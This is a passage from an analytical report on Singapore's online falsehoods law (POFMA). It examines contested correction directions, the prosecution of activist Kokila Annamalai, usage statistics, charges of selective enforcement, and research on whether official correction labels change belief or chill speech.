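Critics' main objection is that the minister who first decides whether a claim is false is often the one being criticised. The manpower minister ruled on claims about the labour market, and the home affairs minister ruled on claims about prisons. In March 2026 the roles of decision-maker and target of criticism overlapped even more.

Declassified UK, a British investigative website, had reported that Israeli military data listed two holders of Singapore passports. On 5 March K Shanmugam, now home affairs minister and coordinating minister for national security, answered questions about the report in Parliament. He said his ministry had no substantiated information that any Singaporean had served in the Israeli forces, and Israel had not replied to a request for information. The Online Citizen published a critical analysis of his answers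 the same day. On 26 March, on Shanmugam's authority, the POFMA Office sent The Online Citizen a correction direction that listed six false statements.

The site complied and published a rebuttal, *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026). The site says it studied public material, such as parliamentary answers and past enforcement, and described what this might reasonably imply. It argues that the government rewrote each inference as a claim to know secret facts and then declared the rewritten version false. It also relies on Shanmugam's assurance to Parliament in 2019 that views based on accurate facts would fall outside the law.

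The strength of this complaint varies between the six statements. According to the direction, the site had claimed that Shanmugam deliberately gave incomplete answers. The site wrote that his reply was "careful, precise, and notably incomplete", and "the response of a lawyer who knows exactly which doors to leave open". Most readers would take the second phrase to mean that he did it on purpose, so the government's paraphrase is fair. It is harder to say whether the claim is a statement of fact. Lawyers do treat a person's state of mind as a fact, but political commentary consists largely of guesses about why politicians act as they do. If each guess counts as a factual claim, most of that commentary could be open to a direction.

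The statements about information are closer to ordinary fact. The government said that it had no information that would let it identify the two people. The site replied that it had only inferred from the formal request to Israel that the government must have had specific information. It added that the Internal Security Department had traced a different Singaporean from an old blog post, as a joint ministry statement on 24 March showed. This is reasonable evidence that the department is good at finding people, but it does not establish that the department had found these two, and a correction on that point is useful to readers.

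The Online Citizen had suggested that the government issued no order against Declassified UK because Declassified UK's report was true. The government explained that it had held back because it could not tell whether the report was true. The Online Citizen's strongest objection questions how the government can call the suggestion false while admitting that the underlying facts are unresolved. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the suggestion was about the government's reasons, and a government can know why it held back without knowing whether two men served in a foreign army.

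The exchange does show that outsiders cannot check the government's account of its own reasons. Two more of the statements concerned why it had not used the Internal Security Act, which allows detention without trial, or the crime of waging war on a friendly state. The site says it described diplomatic and legal constraints and did not claim to know why ministers had acted as they did. Only those involved know the reasons, so the correction amounts to a minister's word about his own motives, and the website bears the burden of proof. Ang Cheng Hock's worry about unequal information applies here far more than it did to published labour statistics.

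East Asia Forum, the Australian academic site, had made a similar complaint about its order in 2025, saying the government attributed claims to an article that its author had not written. A court can cancel an order if the text does not contain the alleged statement. The SDP's partial victory shows that judges will look closely at single words, but the SDP is a political party, and it needed two sets of proceedings and several lawyers to win.

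### How the government's defence holds up

Ministers defend this arrangement by arguing that falsehoods spread too fast to wait for a court ruling, that courts make the final decision, and that the disputed post stays up for everyone to read.

The dates of the contested cases give the argument from speed little support.

| Statement | Published | Order | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP, first Facebook post | 30 November 2019 | 14 December 2019 | 14 |
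| SDP, second Facebook post | 2 December 2019 | 14 December 2019 | 12 |
| The Online Citizen, execution allegation | 16 January 2020 | 22 January 2020 | 6 |
| Kokila Annamalai, first post | 2 October 2024 | 5 October 2024 | 3 |
| East Asia Forum, article on the prime minister | 14 January 2025 | 22 January 2025 | 8 |
| The Online Citizen, parliamentary answers | 5 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 21 |

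In most of these cases, a judge could have held an urgent hearing in the time the minister took to act. The table is not a fair sample of all orders, though, because people seldom contest orders over plain mistakes about a disease or a bank, the cases in which hours matter. The dates support keeping ministerial orders for emergencies and having a judge decide first when the subject is political criticism.

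Under Singapore's Protection from Harassment Act, as in force in 2015, the subject of a false statement could ask a court to bar its continued publication without a notice of the true facts. The court had to find the statement false before making the order. The government tried to use this procedure against a critic of the defence ministry, but in 2017 a majority of the Court of Appeal ruled that the government could not. In 2019 Parliament gave ministers a faster route that did not require a court to rule first.

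The courts do review ministers' orders after they are issued, as the 2021 judgment shows, but review is slow once a case goes beyond the High Court. The SDP waited almost 22 months, a period that included the July 2020 general election, for a ruling that the minister should not have issued half of one order. The order had legal force throughout. An appellant who wins gets the notice removed, but few people who saw it are likely to learn that it was wrong.

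One of the judges, Belinda Ang, backed the third defence. She compared a correction direction to a right of reply and cited the constitutional scholar Thio Li-Ann, who has written that such a right can help the search for truth. The Online Citizen's case in 2026 fits this description quite well, since readers can find its article, the official notice and a long rebuttal, and can make up their own minds. But POFMA differs from a right of reply because the critic has to publish the opponent's verdict at the top of the critic's own work, instead of the opponent replying in his own name. As The Online Citizen told the Court of Appeal, three orders within a few months can also cost a site its income. In 2023 East Asia Forum took an article down rather than keep it up with the notice in the required place.

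### The trial of Kokila Annamalai

Kokila Annamalai refused to take part at all. She campaigns against the death penalty in Singapore, which still hangs people for drug trafficking. On 2 and 3 October 2024 she posted on Facebook and X about the coming execution of Azwan bin Bohari, who was put to death on 4 October. According to the POFMA Office's *Woman to Be Charged with an Offence* (2026), the posts falsely claimed that the authorities set and postpone execution dates arbitrarily and ignore due process, and that the state does not bear the legal burden of proof in drug trafficking cases.

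Whether executions follow a legal procedure, as the first claim disputes, can be checked, but the word "arbitrarily" is a judgement. The second claim exaggerates a real feature of Singapore's drug law, which presumes that a person caught with more than a set amount of a drug meant to traffic it unless the accused proves otherwise. Prosecutors still have to prove the facts that trigger the presumption. A lawyer would call her sentence wrong as written, but a campaigner could say that it describes how such trials feel to the accused.

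The order came on 5 October, along with others to the Transformative Justice Collective, a group that campaigns against the death penalty. Instead of posting the notice, Annamalai published her "I Defy" article and called the order an overreach of ministerial authority, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore activist Kokila Annamalai charged under POFMA over refusal to comply* (2026). The government then opened an investigation and had Meta and X show the notice. "None of this will silence me," she told the press, according to MalaysiaNow (2024).

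In a statement of 31 October 2024, the home affairs ministry replied that the activist had ignored repeated reminders and had never gone to court, although she was entitled to if she believed her posts were true (Singapore Law Watch, *Anti-death penalty activist faces Pofma office probe for defying correction order*). The ministry's point about her choice is fair, because she could have complied, appealed and kept campaigning, as The Online Citizen did. But an appeal would have required her to publish the government's notice first, which was what she objected to.

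Prosecutors charged her on 23 April 2026, more than 18 months after the order. She was the second person charged under the Act. In May, as United Nations members prepared to examine Singapore's human rights record, Amnesty International, CIVICUS and Human Rights Watch called on the government to drop the case. Her trial was the first of its kind, and CNA reported on 7 October 2026 that she was contesting the charge.

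The charge is for disobeying the order, so the truth of her posts may never come up. Her defence would have to be that she had a reasonable excuse. If sincere disagreement with the minister counted as one, recipients could ignore orders they thought mistaken instead of appealing. If it does not, a person can face prison for refusing to call a true statement false, unless she has first persuaded a court to cancel the order. The prosecution makes more sense as a way of ensuring that the next recipient complies than as a way of informing the public, since within weeks of her refusal the platforms were under orders to show her readers the notice. No verdict is known as of early December 2026.

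## How the law has been used since 2019

Annamalai's open refusal is unusual. Most people who receive a correction direction post the notice and never go to court. The POFMA Office's latest tally, to 1 July 2026, lists 92 cases. The table compares it with a separate count from *Five years of Pofma* (Goh, 2024), which reviewed every order up to June 2024 for *The Straits Times*, Singapore's main English-language newspaper.

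| Measure | Goh's count, June 2024 | Official count, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correction directions | 113 | 146 |
| Targeted correction directions | 20 | 39 |
| General correction directions | 5 | 5 |
| Stop communication, disabling and account restriction directions | 0 | 0 |
| Access blocking orders | 3 | 5 |
| Access disabling orders | 4 | 3 |
| Declared online locations | 16 | 27 |

Correction directions, which go to the person who made the statement, make up about 77% of the 190 directions in the official count. Targeted corrections, which go to platforms, make up another fifth. The official totals include orders that ministers later withdrew. These include a correction direction, a targeted correction and a blocking order cancelled in September 2023, when the first dispute with East Asia Forum ended, and another blocking order lifted in June 2026. Declarations have expired for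 16 of the 27 declared online locations and remain in force for the other 11.

The zeros in the table support ministers' claim that they prefer adding facts to removing speech, but they understate how much online content is blocked in Singapore. The government has had internet providers block a site on five occasions. It has also issued three access disabling orders, which require a platform to block a declared online location that breaks the conditions set for it. The government used a different law when it wanted 14 posts blocked in June 2026.

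The share of directions sent to the person who made the statement has also fallen, from 82% up to June 2024 to about 63% in the following two years, because targeted corrections nearly doubled. The second figure is approximate because it comes from subtracting one count from another, and the two disagree slightly about access disabling orders. The most likely explanation for the increase in targeted corrections is that more recipients have refused to post notices, and a single refusal can lead to orders to two or three platforms.

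### During and after the pandemic

Between the start of 2020 and March 2023, 21 of 38 cases (55%) concerned Covid-19. According to Carol Soon, a researcher at Singapore's Institute of Policy Studies, the public accepted these orders most readily. She told Goh that online sentiment had supported them. In April 2020, for example, a Facebook page alleged that the government was hiding infection numbers, and the authorities responded the same day.

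The caseload did not fall after the emergency ended. Ministers used the Act four times before 2020 and 38 times from then until April 2023, which leaves about 50 of the 92 cases for the equally long period from April 2023 to July 2026. If few of the later cases were about the virus, cases on other subjects roughly tripled, from 17 to about 50. A government that wants such a law for health emergencies should expect its ministers to use it for other purposes too.

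Goh's yearly count peaks at 65 orders in 2020 and 43 in 2023. The 2020 peak covers the July general election. Between the writ and polling day, permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in each ministry, stood in for ministers and issued 20 correction directions. Several concerned a claim that the head of the public housing agency had suggested the population would reach 10 million by 2030. The government said she had made no such statement. On 4 July alone, according to the Civicus Monitor, directions over this claim went to two opposition parties and to The Online Citizen and another Facebook page. The 2023 peak reflects a batch of declared online locations and 11 orders about Ridout Road, where two ministers were renting state-owned bungalows.

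The same data support the government's argument about speed more than the contested cases do. Goh found that the most common gap between a post and an order was one day, and false reports about Covid-19, such as one that a train station had closed, often drew an order that quickly. But the average gap was 6.25 days, and one order over a blog post about vaccines took 40. The law can work as quickly as ministers promised in 2019, but they often take longer to use it.

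### Who receives the orders

Three recipients account for 60 of the 163 orders in Goh's total, or 37%. Alex Tan, a government critic based in Australia, received 27, some for Facebook pages he ran, such as the States Times Review. The Online Citizen and its successor site together received 21, and Kenneth Jeyaretnam, who leads the small opposition Reform Party, received 12.

Tan and Jeyaretnam responded in opposite ways. Tan refused to comply with his first order in 2019 on the ground that he was an Australian citizen, according to Mothership's *POFMA was first used 1 month ago* (2019). The POFMA Office opened an investigation, and Facebook received the first order addressed to a platform. Jeyaretnam has complied every time and kept posting. The government declared his website and four social media accounts online locations in December 2023, and the declaration lapsed two years later. In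 March 2025 he received his ninth correction direction. According to the finance ministry's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025), he had claimed that the government deliberately raises land and public housing prices to increase the value of its reserves. The ministry answered that a chief valuer sets fair prices independently, and that it had already told him so in a direction eight months earlier. The public can check how the valuer works, but the claim was also about the government's intent, and a second notice was unlikely to persuade Jeyaretnam on that point after he had rejected the first.

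Other opposition politicians have received orders. The Singapore Democratic Party posted its correction notices, disagreed publicly and sometimes sued. Leong Mun Wai of the Progress Singapore Party took his post down. In February 2024 he resigned as the party's secretary-general to take responsibility for the order, although a correction direction carries no penalty if the recipient obeys it.

Activists, especially those who campaign against the death penalty, are another large group targeted under the law. The Transformative Justice Collective's website and four social media accounts are declared online locations until 20 December 2026, according to a list from the digital ministry (MDDI, 2025). After individual users reposted the group's statements in October 2024, the home affairs minister had the POFMA Office issue Targeted Correction Directions to Meta for 10 Facebook posts and 30 Instagram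 posts (MHA, 2024).

Recent disputes have involved foreign publishers more often. Wong, in *Singapore Again Blocks Australian Academic Website East Asia Forum*, described growing pushback from abroad, citing the disputes with Bloomberg and East Asia Forum. At least three of the five access blocking orders were against foreign sites.

These figures exclude cases that ended with a letter. In October 2021 the home affairs ministry wrote to eight people and a Facebook page that it said had misrepresented Shanmugam's words in Parliament. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts. Only the activist Jolovan Wham received a correction direction, so the official figures include just one of the nine cases.

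### The dispute over selective use

The argument about bias started almost at once. Of the first four uses of the Act, three involved the opposition and one involved Tan. When two members of Parliament asked about perceptions of partisan bias in January 2020, Iswaran, then communications minister, called the pattern a "convergence" or "coincidence" (South China Morning Post, *Singapore defends fake news law, saying it’s a ‘coincidence’ that politicians targeted*). If some recipients had political ties, he said, that was "just the consequence of their actions". Weeks later Singh (2020), in *POFMA*, told students that ministers had used the law against opposition members and government critics, and urged that it serve as a shield and not a sword. Phil Robertson of Human Rights Watch predicted that it would be used "to silence dissenters", according to the Civicus Monitor.

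The pattern changed little over four more years of orders. None of the politicians Goh names as recipients belongs to the ruling party. Soon observed that false statements exist in many parts of the internet, but that the authorities generally act against prominent political figures and activists. She attributed this to those people's influence. Alton Chua, a communication scholar at Nanyang Technological University, credited the government with "calibrated" use of the law, but said he could not tell whether ministers had spared academics or academics had censored themselves.

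Even if every order answers a real falsehood, as the government says, the Act itself could make the pattern of orders lopsided. According to Soon, most orders rest on two grounds, one of which is protecting public confidence in the government. A false accusation can lower that confidence, but a false claim that overstates a ministry's performance will not unless it is exposed. Ministers who applied this ground honestly would therefore still mostly correct critics.

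Every minister belongs to the governing party, so a politician from that party who makes a false statement receives an order only if a party colleague issues one. This is a flaw in the law's design, whether or not any minister has abused the power.

The counts cover only cases in which a minister acted, so they cannot show whether ministers have overlooked false statements by their own side. Testing that would require comparing how ministers treated similar false statements by supporters and critics. The volume of public feedback gives some idea of how many cases the counts leave out. The POFMA Office received 435 pieces of public feedback and enquiries in 2020, according to MCI (2022), as the digital ministry was then called, and ministers issued 65 orders that year. Many of those messages were presumably questions or weak complaints, but a list of the rejected complaints, with reasons,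 would do more to answer the charge of bias than publishing more orders.

Independent researchers at Singapore Internet Watch compiled their own dataset of orders, called POFMA'ed. The International Commission of Jurists cited it in *Dictating the Internet* (2021) when arguing that ministers had applied the Act without enough judicial oversight. In January 2020 the MP Anthea Ong asked the government to consider having ministers state which public-interest ground each order met (MCI 2020). Five years later, the order to East Asia Forum still did not state one.

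### The Online Citizen

The Online Citizen, Terry Xu's news website, has been through more stages of the law than any other local publisher. The site and its affiliated pages had received 24 correction directions by 25 March 2026. MDDI (2026) stressed that the site had challenged three of them in court and lost each time, and that it had not disputed another 20. But the site did not necessarily accept that those 20 were correct. After the 2021 ruling, it had to bear the burden of proof and pay for its own lawyers to challenge an order, so it often had good reason to post the notice instead.

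The Online Citizen's longest absence from the internet began in September 2021, when its site and social media pages went offline in a dispute over foreign funding that it had allegedly refused to disclose. The dispute was unrelated to POFMA. In December the High Court rejected its application to restore them, according to The Star's *Banned Singapore publication, The Online Citizen, loses court bid to restore website* (2021). POFMA has never taken the whole site offline, which helps explain why critics also worry about the older licensing powers.

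The Online Citizen returned, and in July 2023 the government declared its website and its Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn pages online locations for two years. The team moved to a new site, Gutzy Asia, which the government declared an online location in June 2024. The Online Citizen meanwhile received eight more correction directions in two years, on subjects such as the death penalty and financial help for people in need. MDDI's *Operators of The Online Citizen (TOC)'s Online Platforms* (2025) announced a second declaration, which runs until July 2027 and also covers Instagram.

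The law bans earning money from a declared site, and it also bars readers from giving money if they know or have reason to believe that the money will help spread falsehoods in Singapore, as Mothership (2024) explained when the government declared Gutzy Asia. A reader who wants to donate because they like the site's court reporting must therefore guess whether the donation is lawful.

On 23 March 2026 the law minister issued a direction over an article on the reappointment of the attorney-general, Lucien Wong, and this time the site also had to print its correction notice in *The Straits Times*. Fadli Fawzi, an opposition MP, asked why a notice on the offending pages was not enough. Teo replied that falsehoods also spread offline, and that the site had by then been subject to 25 correction directions and two declarations. MDDI (2026) added that the government would decide on print notices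 case by case.

The reply relied on the publisher's history and included no readership figure for the article. It would be more convincing with evidence of how far this claim had spread. A newspaper notice may reach people who heard the rumour from a friend and never saw the original, but it also reaches many people who had never heard the claim, and the publisher has to pay for it. Without evidence of spread, requiring the notice is hard to distinguish from a fine, which the Act does not allow for someone who has posted every notice as ordered.

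Most recently, on 30 June 2026, Teo declared two more sites. They were Heidoh, a news site that the operator of The Online Citizen had set up in 2025, and The Online Citizen's address without the "www". The ministry read the 2025 declaration as covering only the "www" address, so the operator could carry advertising on the other one, and from May 2026 the old homepage sent readers there. MDDI's *The Online Citizen's (TOC) Alternate Website and Heidoh's Website* (2026) called this an attempt to get around the restrictions, which is hard to dispute.

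To declare the new addresses, the ministry needed each to carry three different false statements that were recent and subject to orders. Two articles contained nine such statements, which was enough because the threshold counts statements, not articles. A single article with three false statements could therefore be enough to cut off a site's income for two years. Even so, the government took three months to act after the March directions, while a publisher can set up another address in an afternoon. The Online Citizen and the sites linked to it now account for 13 of the 27 online locations ever declared.

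### How platforms respond

Goh found that every platform that received an order in the law's first five years complied. Facebook was involved in 110 of the 163 orders, far more than individual websites (44) or X (18). In February 2020, the government told Facebook to block the States Times Review page for users in Singapore. Facebook did so, but a spokeswoman called the order disproportionate and warned that the law could overreach. In 2019 Iswaran had described technology companies as a natural check on ministers, but on this evidence they have only occasionally criticized the government in public while still complying with its orders.

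Orders to platforms matter most when the speaker lives abroad or will not cooperate. In August 2025 the comedian Sammy Obeid posted that IMDA, which licenses live entertainment, had made him remove all references to Gaza from his script over several rounds of edits and then rejected it anyway. Teo ordered a correction on 1 September. According to MDDI's *Issuance Of Correction Direction* (2025), IMDA had never discussed the script with him. Obeid did not post the notice, and three days later Teo had the POFMA Office send targeted corrections to Meta and X, according to MDDI's *Minister for Digital Development and Information Instructs POFMA Office* (2025). Teo oversees IMDA, the subject of the claim she judged false, and the POFMA Office is part of IMDA. The government may well have been right about the script, but no one outside its own chain of command had checked before the notices went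 up.

A publisher's own website is harder to deal with because no platform can attach a notice to it. On 9 November 2025 MalaysiaNow, a Malaysian news site, published an article about Singapore's treatment of Pannir Selvam Pranthaman, a Malaysian convicted of drug trafficking there. A correction direction followed on 15 November, and MalaysiaNow publicly rejected it. According to MS News' *M’sian news outlet MalaysiaNow blocked in S’pore after rejecting POFMA order*, MalaysiaNow's editor wrote, "We do not take instructions from our own government," and asked why the outlet would take them from Singapore's.

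On 17 November the government ordered internet providers to block MalaysiaNow's website and had Meta, LinkedIn and X place notices on its posts. The ministry said it blocked the site because MalaysiaNow had refused to comply despite reminders (MDDI, 2025). It also repeated the usual defence that a correction lets readers compare both versions. By the next day, readers in Singapore who visited the website found only a notice about the order and could read neither the disputed article nor the site's other news.

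## What official corrections do to belief and to speech

The government usually defends corrections by saying that readers can compare both versions, but this depends on readers seeing the notice, reading it and believing it. A count of orders cannot show whether they do, a limit that *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a global review of misinformation laws, acknowledges in its own data. Critics claim that the orders also silence people who never receive one, which is just as hard to check because the POFMA Office's figures do not count articles that people decided not to write.

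### How much a label changes belief

Most of what researchers know about warning labels comes from experiments, many of them in the United States, that tested labels by independent fact-checkers. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 21 such experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. The warnings cut belief in false posts by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%, according to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024). If 40 people in 100 would believe a false post without a warning, about 29 would believe it with one.

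Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation and has an interest in this result. The effect on people who distrust fact-checkers matters more for Singapore. Reynolds (2024), in *Fact checks work* for the British Psychological Society, explained that warnings worked on them too, though less well. Among those with the lowest trust, belief fell by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%. A government critic who sees an official notice may therefore still take some account of it.

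Labels have less effect on a real platform than in a survey. *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* drew on the daily editorial meetings of Agence France-Presse, a news agency that checks stories for Facebook. Between December 2021 and June 2023, the researchers compared stories the agency checked with similar ones its staff proposed and then dropped. Checking a story reduced its circulation on Facebook by about 8%. Timing probably explains part of the gap, because participants in an experiment see the warning and the claim together, while a published check arrives after many people have read and shared the story. Correction directions also come late. By Goh's count, the average order came more than six days after the post.

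All of that 8% came from stories the agency rated "False". Singapore's law also covers statements that are only misleading or partly false, and the notice calls all of them false. In cases like the East Asia Forum article, where some of the disputed statements were closer to omissions than inventions, that word is stronger than the evidence supports and may make ministers' corrections more persuasive.

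Platforms publish more favorable numbers. According to Maldita.es, Meta reported that at least 53% of European users who were about to share a post decided not to after seeing a fact-checker's warning. That figure has no comparison group, and some of those users would have decided not to share after seeing any pop-up.

Results also differ between countries and kinds of belief. In *Moving the needle on misinformation?*, Andi and Fletcher tested labels on false coronavirus posts with about 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and Britain and found that the effect depended on the country. Corrections have the least effect on beliefs that form part of someone's view of the world. A meta-analysis of attempts to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, described in PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, found an average effect of 0.16 standard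 deviations. This means the average person who received the correction ended up more sceptical than about 56% of those who did not, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

In 2021 Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood reported on fact-checks they had tested at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Most of the effects were still measurable more than two weeks later. Few experiments follow people for much longer, so it is unclear whether they would still remember a correction if the same rumour returned a year later.

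Labels can also affect how people judge posts without them. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the unmarked false headlines as slightly more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. They called this the implied truth effect. With 92 cases in almost seven years, few Singaporeans can suppose that the government has vetted everything else they read. But on a subject where ministers correct critics often, readers may take the absence of a correction as confirmation. The Online Citizen drew that inference in March 2026 from the lack of an order against Declassified UK.

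### Experiments in Singapore

No experiment appears to have tested a POFMA notice as it looks on a live post. In the closest study, *Fake News Labels and Public Opinion in Nondemocracies* (2025), Yilin Su of University College London ran a survey experiment in Singapore on posts from opposition channels that carried a government "fake news" label. Su registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick a hypothesis to suit the results.

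The label lowered agreement with posts that relied on evidence, especially among government supporters. It had little effect on agreement with politically sensitive posts, which was already low, and did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the content or its source. Ministers could welcome this result, since a correction should change minds about a claim without discrediting the person who made it. A less comfortable reading is that some participants kept their opinion but stopped admitting it. In explaining why labels had so little effect on sensitive posts, Su raises the possibility that people hid their views.

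Su also showed some participants a rebuttal from the opposition account, but it did not restore the agreement lost because of the label. This casts doubt on the idea that readers compare both versions. If readers keep believing the first official verdict, a critic's long and accurate reply will restore little agreement, and a court's cancellation of the order two years later will probably restore less.

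*Fact Checking Chatbot* (Lim, 2024) tested whether it matters who does the correcting. The experiment showed 527 Singapore residents 16 headlines in a mock WhatsApp chat, each with a verdict of true or false. The researchers took the headlines from the government's Factually site and changed some to make them false. They gave half of the headlines the wrong verdict to see how far people would follow it. The chat attributed each verdict to the government portal Gov.sg, to *The Straits Times*, to an AI system or to nobody.

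| Named source of the verdict | Answers that agreed with the verdict | Stated trust in that kind of source (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 68% | 4.51 |
| *The Straits Times* | 61% | 5.01 |
| Nobody | 61% | not asked |
| Gov.sg | 58% | 5.45 |

Participants trusted the government most but followed its verdicts least often. They agreed with those verdicts 58% of the time, and guessing would have produced 50% agreement, so the influence was weak, slightly weaker than that of an unattributed verdict. Lim suggests that people rely less on a government that checks claims about itself, and many of the headlines did concern official policy. Another possible reason is that half the verdicts were wrong, so the chat sometimes showed Gov.sg endorsing a claim that the real government had publicly denied, such as a plan for a population of 10 million. Participants who remembered the denial had reason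 to doubt the verdict. This cannot explain everything, since participants who reported high trust in the government also judged the headlines less accurately.

In the same experiment, participants judged 71% of the headlines correctly when the verdict was right and 47% when it was wrong. The verdict was only a tick or a cross, whereas a real notice links to a page of reasons, which might persuade more people if they click.

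In an earlier experiment at the National University of Singapore (NUS), Elmie Nekmat showed Singaporeans a fabricated story about a fall in HIV cases, which appeared to come either from *The Straits Times* or from an invented site called Red Dot Review. A pop-up alert made people less willing to share the story, and it made a bigger difference when the story seemed to come from the newspaper, because people were already wary of the unknown site. Ministers mostly send orders to individuals and small sites, where an alert has less sharing to prevent.

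The most favourable evidence comes from a survey by the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a Singapore institute that studies security. *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (2024) analysed 1,004 responses from 2023. For each of ten real uses of the law, more than 80% of respondents said they believed the government's clarification over the original post. The researchers concluded that the law was "fit for purpose". But they had no group that saw the post without the clarification, so the survey cannot show how many people had believed the falsehood to begin with. If most had already rejected it, the clarification changed little. Unsure respondents may also have preferred to tell a pollster that they believed the government.

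Together with the experiments abroad, this evidence makes it likely that a correction notice changes some readers' beliefs, mainly about checkable claims such as a station closure or a vaccine risk. It gives much less reason to expect a notice to change beliefs about a minister's motives or the fairness of the death penalty.

### Whether an order spreads the claim

Attempts to suppress a statement sometimes make it famous. People call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph widely known. For *Civil Society Responses to Singapore's Online "Fake News" Law* (2021), Kai Xiang Teo interviewed people who had received orders under the law. One said that an order had raised their online reach more than tenfold, and another compared it to a global loudspeaker. Foreign coverage added to the attention, and the interviewees thought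 Singaporeans tended to trust it.

These are two people's accounts of their own audiences. Neither the government nor the platforms appear to have published traffic or search figures from before and after an order, though Meta could easily produce them. Without such figures, the size of the effect is unknown.

There is some evidence on how many people have seen a falsehood before the government corrects it. *Is this pofma?* (2020) examined a Singapore Telegram group devoted to Covid-19 early in the pandemic. Only six of the 17 falsehoods that the government had identified came up there, in 0.05% of messages. Questions such as "is this fake" were almost ten times as common as messages about the falsehoods.

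The risk that a correction will spread the claim it corrects depends on which order the minister chooses. A targeted correction direction goes only to users who saw the post, so it introduces the claim to nobody new. A notice in a national newspaper, like the one The Online Citizen had to buy in March 2026, also reaches people who had never seen the claim.

### What people say they no longer write

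In 2019 the International Commission of Jurists, a group of judges and lawyers that promotes human rights, objected that the law made the government "the sole arbiter" of permissible information online. Scholars writing in New Mandala, an academic site on Southeast Asia, predicted the same year that it would entrench self-censorship because writers would have to guess how officials would use its broad powers. In January 2025 eleven civil society groups said that orders to anti-death penalty activists "create a climate of fear", according to the Civicus Monitor. A joint submission to the United Nations by CIVICUS lists journalists and opposition politicians among those the law has silenced. Much of this criticism, like Human Rights Watch's early warning about dissenters, is prediction or argument based on the law's text and its targets. There is less evidence about how people have behaved,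 and it suggests that the law's effects are more complicated than fear alone.

Kai Xiang Teo interviewed 17 journalists, academics, activists and political figures in late 2020, five of whom had been involved in a POFMA case. Four said the law by itself had made them warier of publishing online. Seven attributed their wariness to POFMA together with other laws, such as those on defamation and contempt of court, and the other six said it had not changed what they wrote. Few worried about prison. Those who had received orders described a quick process: they got an email identifying the false passages and added the correction notice. They feared losing credibility with moderate Singaporeans once newspapers had reported the order and grouped them with people who spread hoaxes about the virus.

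That fear may be exaggerated, since labels in Su's experiment barely changed how reliable participants thought the source was. But a participant in an experiment sees a label once, while The Online Citizen has received 25 correction directions, so both findings could be right.

The interviews are most convincing on the burden of checking facts. One journalist estimated that political news often took twice as long to produce as a human-interest story, partly because of the extra verification. Another described an important story that waited for years because state agencies would not comment. Before POFMA, an agency that stayed silent lost its chance to give its side, but now it can ignore the reporter's questions and ask a minister to order a correction if the story runs. An activist who had received an order told Teo that they now ignored many requests for help from strangers online because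 they had no way to verify them. For a large newspaper this checking is routine work, but a site with two or three staff may drop the story.

The government could reasonably count some of this as success. A law against falsehoods ought to make people check their facts, and several interviewees said that they now used more evidence. They complained that Singapore has no freedom of information act and that the ministry they are writing about often holds the evidence they need. Gay rights activists said they avoided some subjects, such as health and housing, because they lacked data.

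The sample cannot show how common any of this is, because Teo chose people who were already outspoken and so left out those who had stopped writing. The law was also barely a year old at the time. Some participants had become bolder, publishing point-by-point rebuttals, taking their stories to the foreign press or turning to satire. Academics and climate activists generally thought that ministers did not have them in mind.

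In *How Do Fake News Laws Impact Online Opposition in Nondemocratic Regimes?*, Su (2025) sorted 8,751 social media posts by Singaporean dissidents into topics and scored their tone. After the law came in, the posts dealt less with domestic policy and more with geopolitics and cross-border activism, and their political content became more neutral. Posts written after the government had labelled an earlier one false showed no further change in tone. If the law affects what critics post, it seems to do so through its existence, with individual orders adding little.

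In the conference abstract for this research, Su concludes more firmly that such laws prompt opposition channels to censor themselves. The design does not quite support that, because it compares the same people before and after a date, and Covid-19 changed what everybody was writing about when it reached Singapore less than four months after the Act took effect. A comparison with dissidents in a similar country without such a law would be more persuasive. The shift in topics still fits what the interviewees described, and counting posts avoids relying on people's accounts of their own courage.

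### Researchers and the press

Evidence on fear among researchers comes mainly from a survey of academics by AcademiaSG, a group of Singaporean scholars. Kok's *Singapore academics studying 'politically sensitive' topics feel constrained* reported that most respondents felt free in their own work. However, Times Higher Education's *Groundbreaking Singapore academic freedom survey finds constraints* reported that 16% said they were not free to choose their research area, and that those working on sensitive topics were 1.5 to 3.5 times as likely to feel constrained. Among those who did not feel censored, 64% still said interference and self-censorship existed in the system.

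The survey's organisers found little direct intervention by the state. In a later chapter, George, Chong and Ang describe pressure through administrative decisions, quiet warnings and signals from colleagues, which many academics suspect originate higher up. Rice Media's *The Survey On Academic Freedom Raises As Many Questions As It Answers* found one scholar of race and religion who had experienced "no constraints whatsoever" and another who declined to comment for fear of the consequences for their research. The evidence of caution in the universities is good, but it only weakly supports the claim that POFMA caused it, because it all concerns hiring, promotion and access to data, which shaped academic life long before 2019.

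Press-freedom rankings have the same problem. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists, ranked Singapore 151st of 180 countries in 2019, before the Act took effect, and 160th in 2021. By 2025 Singapore had climbed to 123rd, although ministers had kept issuing orders. The organisation combines a count of abuses against journalists with a questionnaire for experts, but it changed its method in 2022, so scores from before and after that year are not comparable. The ranking also reflects experts' views of the whole media system, including newspaper licensing and broadcaster ownership, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single law.

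Closures would be firmer evidence of an effect on speech, but the clearest one, The Online Citizen's in 2021, resulted from a dispute under other rules. The effects that can be traced to POFMA are smaller. A politician and a journal took down their articles, and sites declared under the law lost the right to earn money.

### The government's reply

The government maintains that a correction adds speech, because the original post stays up. Readers can see both versions "and decide for themselves what is the truth", the home affairs ministry told the press in November 2024 (reproduced in *POFMA no. 79*, on the blog If Only Singaporeans, 2024). Leaving the post up is a gain for speech compared with the older power to take down whole pages.

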